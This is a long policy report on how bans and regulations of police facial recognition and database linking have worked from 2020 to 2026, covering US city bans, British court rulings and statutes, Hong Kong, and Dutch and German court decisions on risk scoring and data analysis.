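The simplest way around a city ban is to ask for help from a police force that isn't under one. The Markup's *Police say they can use facial recognition despite bans* (January 2021) examined 17 bans and found that some officials thought their ban still left them some access to the technology. MacMillan later obtained records of how such access worked.

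San Francisco police asked outside agencies for at least five searches after the ban, in cases of robbery, assault and stabbing, and got no matches. A police spokesman conceded that the requests violated the ordinance, but the department faced no consequences from the city. In Austin, officers received the results of at least 13 searches from police in Leander, a suburb with a Clearview subscription. They explicitly requested six of these by email. One detective wrote to the Leander officer who ran most of the searches, saying that the robbery unit had recommended him. Clearview forbids customers to share access outside their agency, but an officer can still paste the results into an email.

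Facial recognition results that police did not request are harder to classify. A regional intelligence centre in northern California sends leads to local police whenever its analysts find a match, and San Francisco's exception for unsolicited information allows the city's police to use them. Chesa Boudin, the city's former district attorney, alleged that officers exploited this exception by circulating pictures of suspects and waiting for other forces to run them through facial recognition. The police called the claim a conspiracy theory.

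Emails and official reports are strong evidence that particular searches took place, but much weaker evidence of how common the practice was. A detective who telephones a colleague leaves no email and, as MacMillan found, investigators rarely mention facial recognition in their reports. The figures of five and 13 are therefore minimums. The violations of San Francisco's ban came to light because the city's surveillance approval ordinance, though weak, requires the police to report each year on the tools they use.

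### A private network in New Orleans

The New Orleans ordinance of 2022 allowed police to use facial recognition to search for a specific suspect in a violent crime. Officers had to send a still image to a state centre, where two trained examiners had to agree on a match. Police then had to report the search to the city council. The Washington Post's *Police secretly monitored New Orleans with facial recognition cameras* (2025) found that officers had instead been receiving live alerts for two years from Project NOLA, a non-profit run by a former policeman, Bryan Lagarde.

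Project NOLA had more than 200 cameras with face recognition, many of them outside bars and shops, and a watchlist that it drew up itself. In 2023 it put the list at more than 30,000 "local suspected and known criminals". When a camera found a match, an app sent the person's name and location to officers' phones. (The app came from Dahua, one of the Chinese companies on the Entity List, and several cameras looked like Dahua models.)

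City officials argued that none of this broke the law because the police neither owned the cameras nor had a contract with Lagarde. The district attorney compared the alerts to a tip from a neighbour looking out of her window. But the cameras searched the whole French Quarter for people on a watchlist, and in many cases the police had approached Lagarde. In one case, a detective sent him pictures of a man who had snatched a phone. Project NOLA searched old footage for the man's clothing, found a better view of his face, suggested a name and, once police had a warrant, added him to the watchlist. A few days later a camera detected him and officers arrested him, but the police report did not mention the facial recognition.

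Project NOLA claimed in its own Facebook posts to have helped with at least 34 arrests, while the official route had led to one since October 2022. These figures are not strong evidence for live recognition, because neither the group nor the city keeps a full public record and nobody can say how many people the system misidentified. London's police, by contrast, publish results for their deployments.

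The police superintendent, Anne Kirkpatrick, stopped the automatic alerts in April 2025, and Project NOLA's staff then passed on locations by phone, text and email. The ACLU of Louisiana told Michigan Public (2025) that local law had never allowed live recognition by a third party. According to Agaro's *Project Dystopia* (2025), by July the city council was considering an ordinance to authorise the system.

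### Federal agents and the phone in the street

Cities cannot bind federal agencies. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) agents now have an app called Mobile Fortify that lets them check someone's identity and immigration status by pointing a phone at their face or fingers. According to the House Homeland Security Committee Democrats' *Mobile Fortify fact sheet*, the app draws on border systems such as the Traveler Verification Service, which Customs and Border Protection (CBP) uses to check travellers. The privacy group EPIC (2026) reports that ICE does not let people refuse and keeps the data for 15 years.

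San Francisco's ban therefore prevents city police, but not immigration officers, from scanning a pedestrian's face. Until late 2025, CBP also offered a related app to state and local police working with ICE, according to Biometric Update's *Lawmakers move to rein in ICE's use of mobile facial recognition*. Congress has had trouble even getting information. Sen. Edward J. Markey's office published a letter complaining that ICE had missed a deadline for answering senators' questions about the app. In February 2026, Markey and three colleagues introduced a bill to ban ICE and CBP from using the technology and require them to delete what they had collected.

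### Clearview AI beyond the city limits

Clearview scraped its face images from the web without asking the people in them. A city can forbid its police to buy Clearview's service, but it has no power over the company's database, which may include photographs of every resident of the city.

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires companies to get written consent before collecting face templates, and lets individuals sue. The ACLU sued Clearview under the act, and in a settlement of May 2022 the company agreed to stop giving most private companies and individuals access to its database anywhere in the United States. It also agreed not to sell to police or other public bodies in Illinois for five years, until 2027. Police in other states, its main market, could still buy access.

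In a separate class action, a federal judge approved a settlement in March 2025 that gave the victims a 23% stake in Clearview, which could not afford a large cash payment. The lawyers valued the stake at about $52 million. The people whose faces Clearview took will therefore receive more if the business does well, which is an odd incentive for a privacy remedy.

European regulators have imposed large fines on Clearview but have struggled to collect them. Italy, Greece and France each fined the company €20 million in 2022, France added €5.2 million when it failed to comply, and the Netherlands imposed €30.5 million in 2024. These fines total nearly €96 million. Britain also fined Clearview £7.5 million, which the company has challenged in court on jurisdictional grounds. Clearview has no office in the EU and maintains that European law does not apply to it. In October 2025 the Austrian group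 noyb filed a criminal complaint against Clearview and its managers, arguing that they had ignored the regulators' decisions. Since 2025 the EU has also banned this kind of face scraping outright, but the ban is similarly hard to enforce against a company outside the EU. Illinois had more success with a smaller claim because Clearview does business in the United States and has to obey American courts.

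### Wrongful arrests

Yu and Wessler list 14 people whom American police wrongly arrested after a false match. Lancaster (2026), in *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him*, reported that the ACLU's count reached at least 15 in June 2026 with Jalil Richardson. He spent nearly three months in jail over a stolen car sold in Jacksonville, Florida, although time cards showed he was at work at the time. Including Alain Vizcay Osorio, who was arrested in Kentucky in 2024, brings the total to at least 16. A Jacksonville man whom Payne (2026), in *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom*, identifies only as "Nick" would bring it to 17.

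These are only the cases that became public, which can take years. Kimberlee Williams, the fourteenth on the ACLU list, was in Oklahoma when someone defrauded several banks in Maryland. A bank investigator sent a picture of the suspect to an email list of police and private investigators, and someone on the list ran a face search and replied with Williams's name. Police in one county learned the name came from facial recognition, but the investigator told police in two other counties only that someone had "recognized" her. Williams spent six months in jail in 2021, and the ACLU publicised the case five years later. A ban on police searches would not have stopped that search, and two of the three police forces could not have known they were using its result.

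The software supplied the wrong name in each case, but the police could usually have caught the error easily. Porcha Woodruff was eight months pregnant when Detroit police arrested her for a carjacking, and Trevis Williams in New York was eight inches taller than the suspect. In at least seven cases, police put the match in a photo line-up, and a witness naturally picked the person the software had chosen for resembling the culprit. Better software will not prevent this when the real suspect is missing from the database.

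Detroit and the state of Indiana have responded by barring officers from seeking an arrest warrant based only on a facial recognition lead and a photo line-up. Lawsuits have had mixed results. A judge dismissed Woodruff's in 2025, according to Michigan Public's *Woman wrongly accused of carjacking loses lawsuit against Detroit police who used* (2025). In November 2026, however, a federal judge in Kentucky let Osorio's suit against a detective go ahead, holding that the constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI" (ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026)). The detective's department already had a written policy of treating matches only as leads, but that alone did not protect Osorio.

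### The police case and the reply

Police argue that a ban deprives them of leads in serious cases. Some of the Austin searches seem to have worked, including one that identified a man whom prosecutors then charged with aggravated assault after an alleged knife attack. In New Orleans, where an attacker killed 14 people on Bourbon Street on New Year's Day 2025, Kirkpatrick wants the city to run its own live system, with limits such as a rule against identifying protesters. The proposal has some merit, because an official programme would at least have records and a duty to disclose evidence to defendants. Both were missing when a private group did the work.

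Supporters of bans reply that approval rules fail when the body that grants approval wants the tool. The New Orleans council set careful conditions, officers bypassed them, and the council then considered legalising what the officers had done. San Francisco's voters loosened the city's approval process. The criticism is fair, but a council can also repeal a ban, as New Orleans had already done. A ban's more modest advantages are that an officer can understand it without reading a policy and that politicians who want to end it have to do so openly.

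### Congress, New York and the licence-plate cameras

On 25 September 2026, Democrats in Congress reintroduced the Facial Recognition and Biometric Technology Moratorium Act, which would close several of the gaps in city law. Under the bill, as described in IANS's *US Congresswoman reintroduces bill to curb federal use of facial recognition* (2026), federal agencies could not use systems that identify people by face, voice or gait until Congress passed another law allowing it. Some grants to state and local governments would depend on their adopting similar moratoriums, so police in cities with bans would have fewer neighbouring forces to ask for searches. Courts could not admit information that agencies had collected in breach of the act, and victims could sue.

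The bill's prospects look poor. Rep. Ayanna Pressley's office announced the first version in June 2020, and Congress has not passed any version since. Its sponsors also rely on a 2019 federal study for the claim that algorithms may misidentify Black and Asian people up to 100 times as often as white men. But Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man* reports that the best algorithms now show very small differences between groups. Police may not be using the best algorithms, though.

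In New York the debate has moved to private businesses. Madison Square Garden used face recognition to turn away lawyers, and a city council bill, Intro 0213, would ban the practice in arenas, shops and other places open to the public. Mayor Zohran Mamdani endorsed the bill in November 2026, according to the campaign group S.T.O.P. A second city bill and four state bills are also pending, and together they would cover the police, city government, landlords and schools. State legislators passed a bill on private licence-plate readers in October but exempted police networks (Crow's Nest's *New York passes license plate reader bill* (2026)).

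License plate readers have become a more active local issue than facial recognition. Flock Safety's cameras photograph passing cars and let police search for a vehicle across many towns, and bans on facial recognition don't cover them. At least ten local governments moved to curb or drop the cameras between the summer and early November 2026, according to a TechCrunch report listed in Crow's Nest's *Hong Kong Police will add AI facial…* (2026), a digest of surveillance news. Voters in League City, Texas, rejected them, and New Bedford, Massachusetts, decided not to renew its contract. Abuse by individual officers has added to the pressure. One former Florida deputy faces charges of running more than 100 searches on his wife.

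Flock has thousands of customers, so losing ten has little effect on its network, and a driver from League City still passes cameras in other towns. Cities can also have difficulty switching the cameras off. Excelsior Springs, Missouri, put bags over its cameras and then disclosed that they were still capturing drivers' data. The proposed Ban Flock Act, introduced in October, would instead restrict access by barring federal agencies from using plate-reader data (Rowe, 2026, *AOC, Sanders, Merkley roll out bill to ban Flock cameras*).

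### City bans against the five questions

A ban restricts what a city's employees may buy, use or request, and Portland's also restricts businesses. It has almost no force outside the city, so an officer can easily evade it with help from a colleague in the next town, a private camera owner or a federal partner. A rule against using outside results works only if someone discloses where an identification came from.

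The main legitimate use that police lose under the bans is finding leads in robberies and assaults. San Francisco's five improper requests produced nothing, which suggests that police there lost little, but the records don't include cases in which officers obeyed the ban and never made a request.

Enforcement is the weakest part of these bans. Cities investigate their own violations, and San Francisco's 30-day correction period keeps most complaints out of court. Private lawsuits against Clearview have achieved more than any municipal penalty against a police department.

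No study has compared cities before and after a ban, but a rough comparison suggests that bans reduce use. New York has no ban, and its police ran more than 22,000 face searches between 2016 and 2019, according to Ban the Scan, or at least 5,500 a year. For a city of Austin's size, about a ninth of New York's, that would be about 600 a year. Austin's documented searches come to about eight a year. Even if the records include only one search in ten, Austin's rate would be less than a seventh of New York's. But the two police forces differ in many other ways, so Austin's own figures from before 2020 would be a much better baseline.

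## Regulated police use of facial recognition in Britain, 2020 to 2026

While American cities were banning police facial recognition, Britain let its forces keep using it and tried to control how. Parliament never passed a law specifically on the technology. The police relied on their general power to prevent and detect crime, and the courts had to decide whether that power was a sufficient legal basis.

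### The Bridges judgment

Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, came within range of South Wales Police's live facial recognition cameras on a Cardiff shopping street in December 2017 and at a protest outside an arms fair in March 2018. He was not on a watchlist, and the system almost immediately deleted the data of people it did not match to one. The High Court dismissed his claim against the force in 2019, but the Court of Appeal ruled in his favour in August 2020, in *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police*.

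The judges objected to the force's rules, not to the technology itself. Under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, a public body may interfere with private life only "in accordance with the law", which means under rules clear enough to prevent arbitrary decisions. The force's rules gave officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the technology, which the court called the "who question" and the "where question". Officers could list suspects and people wanted on warrants, but also anyone about whom they wanted intelligence. They could also choose almost any location, because the policy did not require reasonable grounds to think that people on the list would be there. The rules as written would have allowed an officer to list a campaigner suspected of no crime and park the van outside a political meeting.

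The force had also failed to assess the privacy risks properly or to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. The manufacturer kept its training data secret, but the court held that this did not relieve the police of their duty under equality law.

Bridges lost on a point that matters more for mass surveillance, his argument that scanning so many people was disproportionate to the few arrests that resulted. The court considered the effect on him negligible and held that the same effect on thousands of others did not give it more weight. That reasoning leaves little room to object to mass surveillance itself, since most of its harm is collective.

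The police could therefore comply by writing better rules. South Wales Police did so, and in 2022 the College of Policing issued national guidance under which an officer of at least superintendent rank normally authorises a deployment. The guidance is not a statute, and William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, still noted differences in practice between the forces he had recently observed (*Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response*, 2026).

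### A protester on the Moscow metro

The European Court of Human Rights went further in *Glukhin v Russia* (2023). In August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin travelled on the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a detained activist. Police found pictures of the journey on Telegram, identified him and arrested him in the metro a week later. A Russian court fined him for failing to give notice of a demonstration.

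Glukhin could not prove that the police had used facial recognition, because Russian law did not require them to record its use or tell him about it. The judges inferred it from how quickly the police had found him. They ruled unanimously that Russia had violated his privacy and his freedom of expression, and held that live facial recognition requires the highest level of justification. Glukhin's minor offence did not meet that standard, because nobody had accused him of violence or of endangering anyone.

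The ruling did little for Russians, since Russia had left the Convention system in 2022, but British courts have to take it into account. The ruling also fills a gap in the Bridges judgment. Precise rules would not have made the Russian operation lawful, because the judges objected to its purpose.

### Accuracy in tests

The Bridges ruling on equality gave the police a reason to commission independent tests. In 2023 the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Britain's measurement institute, published a study of the live system that the London and South Wales forces used. Volunteers walked past the cameras in real deployments. The Home Office's figures of 89% detection and one false alert per 6,000 faces come from this study. They apply to a threshold of 0.6 on the supplier's scale and a watchlist of 10,000 images. With a watchlist of 1,000, the system raised about one false alert per 60,000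 faces. Both rates work out to about one false match per 60 million comparisons, so shortening the list reduces false alerts in proportion.

At settings of 0.6 and above, NPL found no statistically significant difference in false alerts between ethnic groups. Below 0.6, the system made more errors with Black people. The first finding is limited evidence of equal accuracy, because the system produced no false alerts at 0.64, and a test with hardly any errors cannot show whether errors would be spread evenly across groups.

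London's figures give some reason to doubt that the system is even-handed across racial groups. In the year to September 2025, the Metropolitan Police (the Met) counted ten false alerts, eight of them for Black people. Even if four in ten passers-by had been Black, an even-handed system would produce a result at least that lopsided only about once in 80 times. The make-up of the watchlist could partly explain this. Software tends to confuse people who look alike, so a list with many Black faces will produce more false alerts for Black passers-by.

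The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the main international comparison of algorithms, mostly on still photographs such as mugshots. Its results look much better than NPL's, but the tests involve different tasks. William Crumpler of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a US think tank, pointed out in 2020 that one leading algorithm's error rate in NIST's tests rose from 0.1% on good mugshots to 9.3% on pictures taken "in the wild". The British cameras missed 11% of listed people, which is close to the 9.3% error rate. The best algorithms also show only small demographic differences, but a force that uses a weaker product or a low threshold can't assume the same.

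In December 2025, the National Physical Laboratory published test results for the Police National Database's retrospective facial recognition search tool. At one setting, the tool wrongly suggested a match for 0.04% of white people, 4.0% of Asian people and 5.5% of Black people who were not in the database. For Black women, the rate was 9.9%. The *Guardian* and Liberty Investigations reported that police chiefs had learned of the bias in 2024 and ordered a higher match threshold, but reversed the order within weeks after forces complained that the share of searches producing a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%. Many of the lost matches were presumably wrong, but the police could reverse the change because they set their own accuracy standard. In November 2026, the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* promised a replacement algorithm "without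 bias" from 2027.

### Results on the street

Police now publish enough figures for a rough comparison of live deployments. London's figures cover the year to September 2025. Western Australia's come from a five-month trial that ended in October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *WA Police Facial Recognition Trial* (2026) describes the trial, and Radar Digital's *Facial recognition in Australia* (2026) gives the total number of alerts.

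| Deployment | Faces scanned | Alerts | Arrests | Arrests per 100,000 scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| London | about 3.1 million | 2,077 | 962 | 31 |
| Western Australia | 1,380,882 | 292 | 122 | 8.8 |
| of which the Perth Royal Show | 223,749 | 15 | 3 | 1.3 |

At the Perth show, a family event, police scanned about 75,000 faces for each arrest, compared with about 3,300 in London. The gap is a practical argument for addressing the Court of Appeal's "where question", because a force that can scan only where it has reason to expect wanted people will scan fewer others for each arrest.

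Western Australia's police reported that their nine wrong alerts were 0.00065% of scans, but those alerts were 3.1% of all alerts. London's ten wrong alerts were about 0.5% of its alerts. Neither force can say how many people on its watchlist walked past undetected.

Smaller British forces have been adopting facial recognition quickly. Cambridgeshire's first two operations, in Peterborough in May and June 2026, scanned 56,534 faces against lists of fewer than 600 people and produced ten alerts, and officers confirmed nine of them (McMillan (2026), in *ALL YOUR FACES ARE BELONG TO US*). Bedfordshire's police have made more than 100 arrests since 2025, according to Roffe (2026), in *Over 100 arrested since Live Facial Recognition rollout by Bedfordshire Police*. Hampshire's police scanned 406,001 faces, as Crow's Nest noted in October. That total alone doesn't measure benefit, since the same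 number of scans would have led to about 125 arrests at London's rate of arrests per scan and about 36 at Western Australia's.

Many alerts are for people the police are not seeking to arrest. At the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival, police used live facial recognition to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven for breaching their conditions. In Western Australia, officers approached 146 registered offenders, more people than they arrested. Checking that offenders are complying with their conditions is a reasonable police task, and some of those arrests may have prevented serious harm. But police are then also using the technology to supervise people who have served their sentences, which is closer to social control than catching a fugitive is.

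### Does it reduce crime?

An arrest count cannot show whether police would have found the same person without facial recognition, perhaps by visiting their home. It also leaves out how many suspects prosecutors later charged, what the officers beside the camera van would otherwise have been doing, and whether anyone stayed away from a protest because of the cameras. Hong Kong's police credited their camera network with helping to arrest 2,831 people by the end of October 2026, before they had added facial recognition to it. If they now attribute every arrest involving the network to the new software, the total will be high whether or not the software helped.

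The Home Office's main evidence on crime comes from Croydon in south London, where the Met tested fixed cameras between October 2025 and March 2026. Police made 173 arrests, and recorded crime in the area fell by 10.5% from the previous year. Without figures for a similar area that had no cameras, nobody can tell how much of the fall the cameras caused. Crime might have been falling across London, or offenders might have moved a few streets away.

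The best comparison comes from the United States. In *Police facial recognition applications and violent crime control in U.S. cities* (2024), Thaddeus Johnson and colleagues compared 268 cities between 1997 and 2020. They found that violent crime and homicide fell in cities that adopted facial recognition relative to the others, with no increase in racial disparities in arrests for violence. But in a 2022 analysis of more than 1,000 cities, Johnson and others had linked facial recognition to wider racial disparities in arrests. Cities that buy facial recognition probably invest in other police technology too, so its effect is hard to isolate. American police have also mostly used it for retrospective searches, so these results are weak evidence about live cameras such as those in Croydon.

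### The safeguards announced in November 2026

The government consulted the public on a new legal framework in December 2025. In its *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2025), the Home Office promised a response within 12 weeks, but the response came on 4 November 2026, nearly nine months after the consultation closed.

The main proposal is a law requiring police use of facial recognition to be proportionate and "intelligence led". The Home Office says the second term means that officers would use it only when they believe wanted people could be in an area. Policing minister Sarah Jones said the law would define permitted purposes, including catching wanted criminals and finding missing people, and that she would not expect police to use the technology over an unpaid parking fine (Rhodes (2026), in *Sarah Jones sets new Uk Government Facial Recognition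 Safeguards for 2026*).

This would answer the "where question" in statute, but the answer may be weak. Wanted people *could* be present on any busy street in London, so the test will restrain the police only if they have to name the people they expect to find and give grounds for expecting them. It could also permit cameras at a large demonstration, where at least one person probably has an outstanding warrant. In its announcement, the Home Office mentioned no special rule for protests and did not say who would have to approve a deployment.

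The government also plans an independent watchdog that would take over and extend the work of existing bodies. It would advise on standards, monitor compliance and, in extreme cases, take enforcement action that could lead to a court injunction stopping a force from using the technology. Police technology would need rigorous independent tests for bias by age, sex and race. A statutory code of practice would set detailed rules for all forces, and a separate code would cover shops and other businesses. The wider framework would extend to other public bodies, according to the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026).

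None of this is law yet. The government intends to legislate through a Police Reform Bill, which it had not introduced in Parliament by 17 November. Webster welcomed the direction but listed what was missing, including how the law would measure necessity and proportionality, which safeguards would be in the Act itself rather than the code, and whether the watchdog would have enough money. Where the safeguards are placed matters because a government can usually change a code more easily than an Act.

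### Approval by an inspector in Hong Kong

Hong Kong switched on facial recognition across its SmartView camera network on 16 November 2026, twelve days after the British announcement. The network has more than 10,000 cameras, and the police plan to have about 60,000 by 2028, according to The Standard's *Police to add AI facial recognition to Smart View CCTV system* (2026). The police also want to connect cameras in shopping malls.

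*Facial recognition and mall cameras in Hong Kong's SmartView programme* (2026), a digest of local reporting, says that an officer of at least inspector rank must approve each use of the system. Police can search recorded footage for a suspect's face or set the system to alert them when a particular person appears. In a trial in October, they found a care home resident in their eighties within an hour and a half of the person being reported missing.

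Approving each use is stricter on paper than the British system of authorising a whole deployment, but it is a much weaker safeguard in practice because the inspector works for the force that wants the search and no outside body has to agree. The permitted purposes are also wide enough that an inspector could approve a search for a peaceful protester like Glukhin. The police told the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* that the network is meant to protect national security and public order as well as to fight crime (Zhao, 2026, *Hong Kong's AI-powered surveillance camera network also safeguards national security*).

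Data retention may matter even more than approval. Hong Kong's police generally delete footage after about a month but can keep facial recognition data, including when and where a person appeared, for up to 180 days. Cambridgeshire's police say that they automatically delete the biometric data of people who trigger no alert, and delete images linked to an alert within 24 hours. British police can use a live facial recognition van to find someone who walks past today, but not to reconstruct where that person has been over the previous months. Retrospective searches of ordinary camera footage could eventually let them do that too, so a law concerned mainly with live vans would miss a large part of the problem.

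### Does regulation legitimise expansion?

Critics of the British approach say rules make the technology respectable and so help it to spread. The campaign group StopWatch argues that police have repeatedly introduced biometric surveillance first and looked for a legal justification afterwards. Events since Bridges partly support this. The police lost the case, rewrote their policies and then scanned far more people. The government also put £11 million into tripling the number of live facial recognition vans before it had a bill to regulate them.

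The uses are also widening. Home Office documents now describe live facial recognition for administrative immigration enforcement, according to The Dispute Index's *Home Office defends immigration facial recognition; groups object* (2026). Kaelynn Narita of the3million, a group that represents EU citizens in Britain, warned that mistaken immigration records could cause the system to flag people wrongly. More accurate face matching would not prevent this, because the software would be correctly matching a person to a mistaken record.

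Supporters of regulation reply that use was growing anyway. Big Brother Watch itself complains in *BBW Response to Home Office Consultation on Police Use of FRT* (2026) that the technology has spread among police and businesses without any specific legislation. The Independent Reviewer of Terrorism and State Threat Legislation wrote in *Response to Biometrics Consultation 2025/6* (2026) that the existing framework gave neither the police nor the public enough confidence. Clearer law may increase use by giving the police that confidence, since some forces have probably held back for fear of being sued.

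The reply is a convincing argument against leaving things as they are, but a government can also settle the law before it lets the police begin. Scotland's government intends to do this, according to Computer Weekly's *Scottish minister clarifies police facial-recognition approach* (2026). Privacy International wants Parliament to ban all live use, and any facial recognition at protests. A ban limited to protests seems easier to defend, because it would protect the people with most to fear from identification and prevent few arrests. Buying the vans first has made either ban harder in England and Wales, because ministers would now have to take away a tool they have praised for thousands of arrests.

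### British regulation against the five questions

British rules restrict where, when and against whom police may use facial recognition, and leave the cameras, software and image databases in place. (The EU also lets police use it live, but only under exceptions to a ban.)

A police force can evade the rules without breaking them if it can draw up a broad watchlist or describe any city centre as a place where wanted people might be. It can also lower the threshold for retrospective searches, or receive information from a shop that runs its own facial recognition system.

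Regulation hinders legitimate policing much less than a ban would. Police can still look for violent suspects and missing people, and lose mainly the speculative deployments that produce few arrests. They also lose some leads when match thresholds are raised, as the dispute over the Police National Database showed.

*Enforcement.* The police currently authorise their own deployments, and anyone who objects has to go to court. Bridges won his case more than two and a half years after he was first scanned. A watchdog that could seek an injunction would be an improvement, provided its budget did not depend on the department that pays for the police's facial recognition vans.

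*Evidence of effect.* London's few false alerts suggest that testing and a high match threshold have reduced mistaken stops. There is no sign that the rules have reduced the number of people scanned. South Wales Police scanned roughly half a million faces in the trials that led to the Bridges case, and forces in England and Wales scanned about nine times as many in 2024 alone.

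## Limits on linking databases and scoring people, 2020 to 2026

A facial recognition match gives the police a name, and what else they learn depends on which records they can link to it, such as car registrations, benefit payments, phone calls and old witness statements. Some courts and legislatures have therefore tried to limit this linking. European judges set their main legal tests between 2020 and 2023, while the US government has been removing barriers between its databases since 2025.

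### How data fusion works

Linking databases starts with working out which records belong to the same person. A shared tax number makes this easy. Without one, software compares names, birth dates and addresses, and gives more weight to matches that are less likely to happen by chance. In the standard method, which Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter published in 1969, each matching field adds log(*m*/*u*) to a score. Here *m* is the chance that the field agrees when both records belong to the same person, and *u* is the chance that it agrees when they belong to different people.

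Linking records by surname and birth date produces false links mostly for people with common surnames. If 1% of people have a suspect's surname and one in 25,000 has the same birth date, about four strangers in a database of 10 million will share both (10,000,000 × 0.01 ÷ 25,000). If only one person in 100,000 has the surname, the expected number falls to 0.004.

The next step is to build a graph, a network in which each person, phone, car or address is a point and each recorded connection is a line. If each person is linked to 50 others, an investigator who follows the links two steps out from a suspect can reach up to 2,500 people, and three steps out up to 125,000, nearly all of whom have nothing to do with the crime. The investigator can also search the graph for, say, everyone who phoned the suspect and owns a white van, or have the software rank people by a score.

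Removing names from the data does little to prevent any of this. *Unique in the Crowd* (de Montjoye, Hidalgo and colleagues, 2013) examined fifteen months of phone records from 1.5 million people, which gave each person's position by hour and nearest antenna. Four such points were enough to single out 95% of the people. Making the records ten times coarser reduces uniqueness by only about a fifth, because uniqueness falls roughly with the tenth root of the resolution.

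*The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets* (Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye, 2021) estimated that four location points would single out 93% of 60 million people, which counters the objection that people stop being unique in a larger crowd. The estimate comes from a model fitted to a sample of one million, and the proven lower bound was only 22% with four points, rising to 87% with five. The share also varies between places, and was nearly 75% in Shenzhen according to *Re-Identification Risk versus Data Utility for Aggregated Mobility Research*. A unique trace doesn't include a name, but if a phone spends every night at one house and every working day at one office, identifying its owner takes little further research.

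### SyRI and the right to check a score

The Dutch government used SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie) to look for fraud in benefits, allowances and taxes. Agencies pooled their files, and a risk model gave each person points for suspicious circumstances, with more points for rarer ones. Anyone above a cut-off became a potential case for investigators. The indicators included two claimants seeming to live together while registered at different addresses, and a person with several lock-up garages registering several vehicles in a short time.

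In February 2020, The Hague District Court struck down the legislation behind SyRI (*SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights*, 2020). The judges considered whether the law fairly balanced fighting fraud against the right to private life. They accepted that fraud was a serious problem, citing about €153 million a year in social security fraud and between €500 million and €1 billion in welfare fraud, and did not require the state to prove in advance that SyRI worked.

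The law failed in court because nobody outside the government could check how the system worked. The government published neither the indicators nor the model, and did not tell people when it filed a risk report on them. It described the model as a simple decision tree, but the judges could not verify this. They also found it "hard to imagine any type of personal data" that SyRI could not process. No independent body reviewed projects before they began. Agencies had used SyRI only in so-called problem districts, which created a risk that the model would treat poverty or an immigrant background as a sign of fraud.

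A transparency test is limited because a government can pass it by documenting its system better. In 2024 the Dutch parliament adopted a new law on data sharing between public bodies that critics call "Super SyRI". Still, a state that has to disclose its indicators must be willing to defend them in public, and a claimant who knows them can contest a mistake, for example by showing that a second garage belongs to a brother.

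### The German test for police analysis

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court set a stricter test three years later. Hesse and Hamburg had allowed their police to link and analyse separate databases to prevent serious crime. Hamburg's police had not yet used the power, but Hesse's used it thousands of times a year through hessenDATA, a version of the Gotham program made by the US company Palantir.

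The judges ruled both provisions unconstitutional in February 2023. According to the Federal Constitutional Court's *Legislation in Hesse and Hamburg regarding automated data analysis* (2023), a press release on the judgment, analysing stored data interferes with people's rights separately from collecting it, because the analysis can produce knowledge that was in none of the original records. How strong a reason the police need depends on how much the law allows the analysis to reveal:

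| What the analysis can reveal | What the police need |
|---|---|
| Far-reaching profiles, from broad data or complex methods | An identifiable danger to life, liberty or something of similar weight |
| Less intrusive results | An identifiable danger to an interest of considerable weight, or weaker grounds if life or liberty is at stake |
| Only what officers could realistically have found by hand, more slowly | Respect for the purpose for which the data were collected may be enough |

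An "identifiable danger" exists when facts point to a particular kind of event in the foreseeable future and to particular people. An attack need not be imminent, but a general suspicion is not enough.

Much depends on how strictly the word "realistically" in the last row is interpreted. A police force that could compile one person's file by hand could not compile 100,000, so a strict reading would preserve some of the protection that the cost of labour used to give. Under a loose reading, only what officers could learn about a single person would matter, regardless of the change in scale.

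Both states had allowed police to analyse unlimited amounts of data by any method, including self-learning systems and searches for mere statistical anomalies. The analysis could therefore include witnesses and other innocent people whose details happened to be on file. The governments pointed out that the software could not yet do everything the text permitted. The judges replied that they had to assess what the law allowed, whatever the current state of the technology. This principle is valuable for AI rules because police would otherwise gain new powers with each software update.

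### SCHUFA and the decisive score

In December 2023, the EU's highest court ruled on scoring by private companies in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA calculates the probability that someone will repay a loan and sells the score to banks. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that seriously affect a person and are based solely on automated processing. But SCHUFA could argue that it only calculated the score and that the bank made the decision, while the bank could not explain how the score was calculated.

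The judges closed this gap by treating the score itself as an automated decision if the client gives it a "determining role", according to the Court of Justice's *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023). Such decisions are unlawful unless an exception applies, such as a national law with suitable safeguards. The judges also barred credit agencies from keeping records of discharged debts longer than the public insolvency register, which deletes them after six months. Agencies such as SCHUFA had kept them for three years.

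The Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information's *Effects of the Schufa judgement on AI applications* (2023) described the ruling as groundbreaking for decisions based on AI generally. An employer who buys a ranking of job applicants, for example, could no longer avoid the rule just by having someone sign the rejection letters. A company can still argue that its staff weigh each score properly, and an outsider will find it hard to prove otherwise. The GDPR also does not cover police work, which has its own directive with a similar but separate rule. (The EU has since banned some social scoring by statute.)

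### The German dispute over Palantir

German politicians responded to the 2023 judgment by writing more laws. On the day of the ruling, Bavaria's interior minister promised a legal basis for the state's own analysis system, VeRA (Euro Security, *Herrmann*, 2023). Bäuerle (2026), in *Neues Spiel, neues Glück*, describes a wave of federal and state legislation since then, and two of the new laws already face constitutional complaints. Bäuerle also notes that the Constitutional Court has ruled on the security agencies' handling of information nearly three dozen times before, and has usually asked for improvements instead of rejecting an instrument. Baden-Württemberg bought Palantir's software in 2025 before it had a law allowing the police to use it.

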